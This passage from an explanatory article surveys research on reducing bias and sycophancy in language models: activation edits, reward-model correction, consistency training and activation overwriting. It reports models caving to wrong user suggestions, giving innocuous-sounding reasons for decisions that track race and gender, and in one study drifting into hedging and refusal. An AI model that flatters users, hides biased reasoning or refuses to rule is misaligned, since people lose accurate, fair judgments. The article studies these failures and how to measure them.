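The models' stated reasons never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one case, the model accepted Tamika Williams, explaining that the skills from her government work would transfer, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so the problem is visible only when the two decisions are compared.

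### Moving activations to a neutral point

Kumar and Chopra reduced deference to users by deleting one direction from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it stores at each layer of its processing. Karvonen and Marks used a gentler version for race and gender.

The researchers first ran the model on a separate set of invented decision prompts, some about Black people and some about white people. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group, r(B) and r(W), and took the difference. Some activations vary a lot whatever the text is about, so they divided each entry of the difference by the standard deviation of that activation. They then scaled the result to length 1 to get the race direction, u.

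The dot product r · u measures how far a list of activations lies along that direction. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups:

b = ½ [r(B) · u + r(W) · u].

When the model later reads a real résumé, the intervention replaces each list of activations v with

v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the average for Black people lies at 2 along the race direction u and the average for white people at 6, so b, the midpoint, is 4. The formula moves a list at 1 or 5.5 to 4 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer and every position in the text.

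The choice of the midpoint mattered. Deleting the directions amounts to setting b to zero. In early trials, this left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, probably because zero is too far from the values those models normally produce.

With the edit in place, the gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, even in the realistic tests where instructions had failed. The edit also worked on a clue that a redactor might have left in. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The edit removed most of that preference. Differences in college prestige alone are unlikely to explain this result, because the edit was built from prompts about race.

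Karvonen and Marks tested the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, to see what else the edit had changed. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

The effect on hiring decisions is less clear. In the realistic setting, the edit raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% and cut Mistral Small's from 39.7% to 32.9%. The removal of bias, which Karvonen and Marks consider the main cause of such changes, can't fully explain Gemma's rise of 13.5 points. Raising white candidates to the Black candidates' rate lifts the average by half the gap. A 12-point racial gap, the largest average gap they report, would therefore account for 6 points, and an equally large gender gap for another 6. The edit seems to have made Gemma more lenient in general.

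The experiment compared the groups only with each other, so it doesn't show whether Gemma would have accepted 67% of the résumés without knowing anyone's race or gender. Running the same résumés without names or pronouns would provide that baseline.

### Correcting the models that score answers

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers. If agreeing with the user earns a higher score, the chatbot may learn to agree. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for this problem. They took questions for which each reward model scored the right option highest and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the suggested answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time.

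The researchers tried to remove this by deleting a direction, which they found by comparing responses that agreed with the user's suggestion and responses that disagreed. The same method had worked fairly well against a bias towards long or short answers and against a dislike of hedged ones, but it worked badly for agreement. The table shows four of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, before and after the correction. The last column covers questions that the reward model had got wrong on its own.

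| Reward model and questions | Gave in to a wrong suggestion | Accepted a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, mixed tasks | 36.5% → 16.0% | 57.0% → 16.8% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B, MMLU | 23.9% → 22.3% | 43.4% → 38.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, school maths | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |

The rate of giving in fell in 17 of the 20 combinations, but no combination improved on both rates. On school maths, the correction made both rates worse for AllenAI's model. Its 27.6% is close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four options, so the correction may have damaged its basic ability to rank maths answers.

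Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user overlaps with useful signals inside these models, which makes sense because a user who offers an answer is often right. They did not train a chatbot with a corrected reward model, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown.

### Training on blind answers

A developer can also use consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same verdict it gives when it can't see the user's identity. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tests two forms of it. Both start with a pair of prompts, a clean question and the same question with the user's preference for a wrong answer added.

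In the output version, which James Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model first answers the clean question. The developer then trains it to give the same answer when the question includes the preference. The activation version instead trains the model by penalising the squared distance between its activations (its internal numbers) for the two prompts, over the text that both prompts share at the end.

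The researchers tested the trained models on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion added. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
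| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the ordinary exam, with no suggestion, moved by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Training on the model's own answers helped keep it stable. When the researchers trained Gemini on old answers from GPT-3.5 instead, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

These percentages include ordinary mistakes as well as sycophancy. Before training, Gemini chose the suggested wrong answer 14% of the time, but it also got about 10% of questions wrong with no suggestion, so some of the 14% must be mistakes it would have made anyway. Counting only the questions whose answer changes between the clean and the altered prompt would separate the two.

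The blind answer can also be wrong, and then the training teaches the model to keep its mistake. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) included 239 training questions on which the suggestion was correct. Gemma 2 2B's blind answer disagreed with the suggestion on 144 of them, so the output version trained the model to reject the right answer on those questions.

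Researchers compared four kinds of consistency training on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Before training, the models followed a suggestion on more than half of the questions they got wrong without one. After training, they followed suggestions far less often, and correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The researchers then adjusted the training answers to reflect whether the suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the training's overall effect.

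Ignoring the cue completely is right in the flatmates' case but a defect in the plumber's, because the plumber's opinion about the valve should still count.

The position of the suggestion also mattered. In all the training prompts, it came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth, and one made Llama slightly worse than before training. This matters because real users often put their opinion last. Varying the position during training helped when the suggestion came at the end, but in Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the start. Both models are small, and larger ones may generalise better.

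Consistency training can even strengthen the behavior it is meant to reduce. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven forms of it to open-weight models that they had trained to misbehave. Some of these models had learned to confirm whatever answer a user gave to an arithmetic problem. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this habit in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it stronger. Most of the seven methods reward a model for agreeing with itself and never remove the user's opinion, but the seven also include the two that Irpan and colleagues tested. A model with such a strong habit is an extreme case, but a developer should still run the paired test both before and after training.

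### Resisting pressure while accepting evidence

A model can resist every pushy user by never changing its answer, so Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, score two abilities together. "Resist" measures how often the model keeps its answer under mere pressure, and "update" measures how often it changes its answer when the evidence calls for it.

One study uses puzzles in which the right degree of belief follows from Bayes' rule. Each puzzle has two possible states of the world, some clues of stated strength and a user who disagrees with the model. The prompt states how reliable the user is, so the same disagreement can be evidence in one version and pressure without evidence in another. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 77% of the time under pressure without evidence. It also gave way 54% of the time to a user whose stated reliability was no better than a coin toss.

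To apply the remedy, the researchers first run the model on a rewritten prompt that keeps the evidence but removes the pressure, and record its activations in a few late layers at the point where it settles on an answer. They then run the model on the original prompt and overwrite the activations at that point with the recorded ones.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Resist | Update |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 88% |
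| Training only to resist | 100% | 1% |
| Overwriting from a second run | 100% | 100% |
| Single-run version | 73% | 97% |

The perfect score is not very surprising, because overwriting the activations that carry the answer makes the model give the answer from the clean run. That run requires the identity to be redacted first, so a developer who only wants the verdict could take it from the clean run directly. Yang and Yeung therefore describe the result as an upper bound, not a finished product. The single-run version is closer to something a company could use, because a small trained component replaces the second run, but the researchers tested it on only 50 cases.

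On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the method also cut the rate at which three models gave in to an insistent user from between 58% and 90% to zero. When a reliable source corrected Qwen's mistake while the user pushed a different wrong answer, Qwen followed the source 84% of the time with the method, up from 62% without it.

Separating pressure from evidence is easy in puzzles built for the purpose, but harder when one sentence contains both, as in "I've been a plumber for thirty years and I'm telling you it's the valve". Yang and Yeung expect the method to over-correct or under-correct in such cases. A redactor would face the same problem.

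### How they compare with redaction

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction and a fresh copy | The prompt | Editing and at least one extra run per case | Can remove evidence or leave clues |
| Editing activations | The model's internals | Finding the directions once, then little per case | Some loss of ability, possible shift in all verdicts |
| Correcting a reward model | Control of training | Finding the direction once, then training a chatbot | Correct suggestions count for less |
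| Consistency training | Permission to train the model on paired prompts | One round of training | Correct suggestions count for less |
| Overwriting from a clean run | The model's internals | A clean prompt and an extra run per case | Errors in the clean prompt carry over |

A firm that rents a commercial model usually can't access its activations, so redaction is the only method in the table that it can apply without the developer's help.

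Redaction is also the easiest method to inspect, because an auditor can read the prompt and see that the name is gone. To find out whether a name still affects an edited or retrained model, the auditor has to run paired tests. These have to include some cases where the user is right and some where the cue appears in an unfamiliar place.

A model can pass a paired test without judging well. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes training a model to use the same tone for both sides of a political question. Rewarding only consistent tone pushed the model towards hedging and refusal. A chatbot that declined to rule on any washing-up dispute would also show no bias towards the user. If it still gave verdicts under neutral headings, comparing those with its other answers would expose the problem.

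A developer who chooses one of these methods therefore still has to redact a few hundred test cases carefully, but doesn't have to redact every user request.
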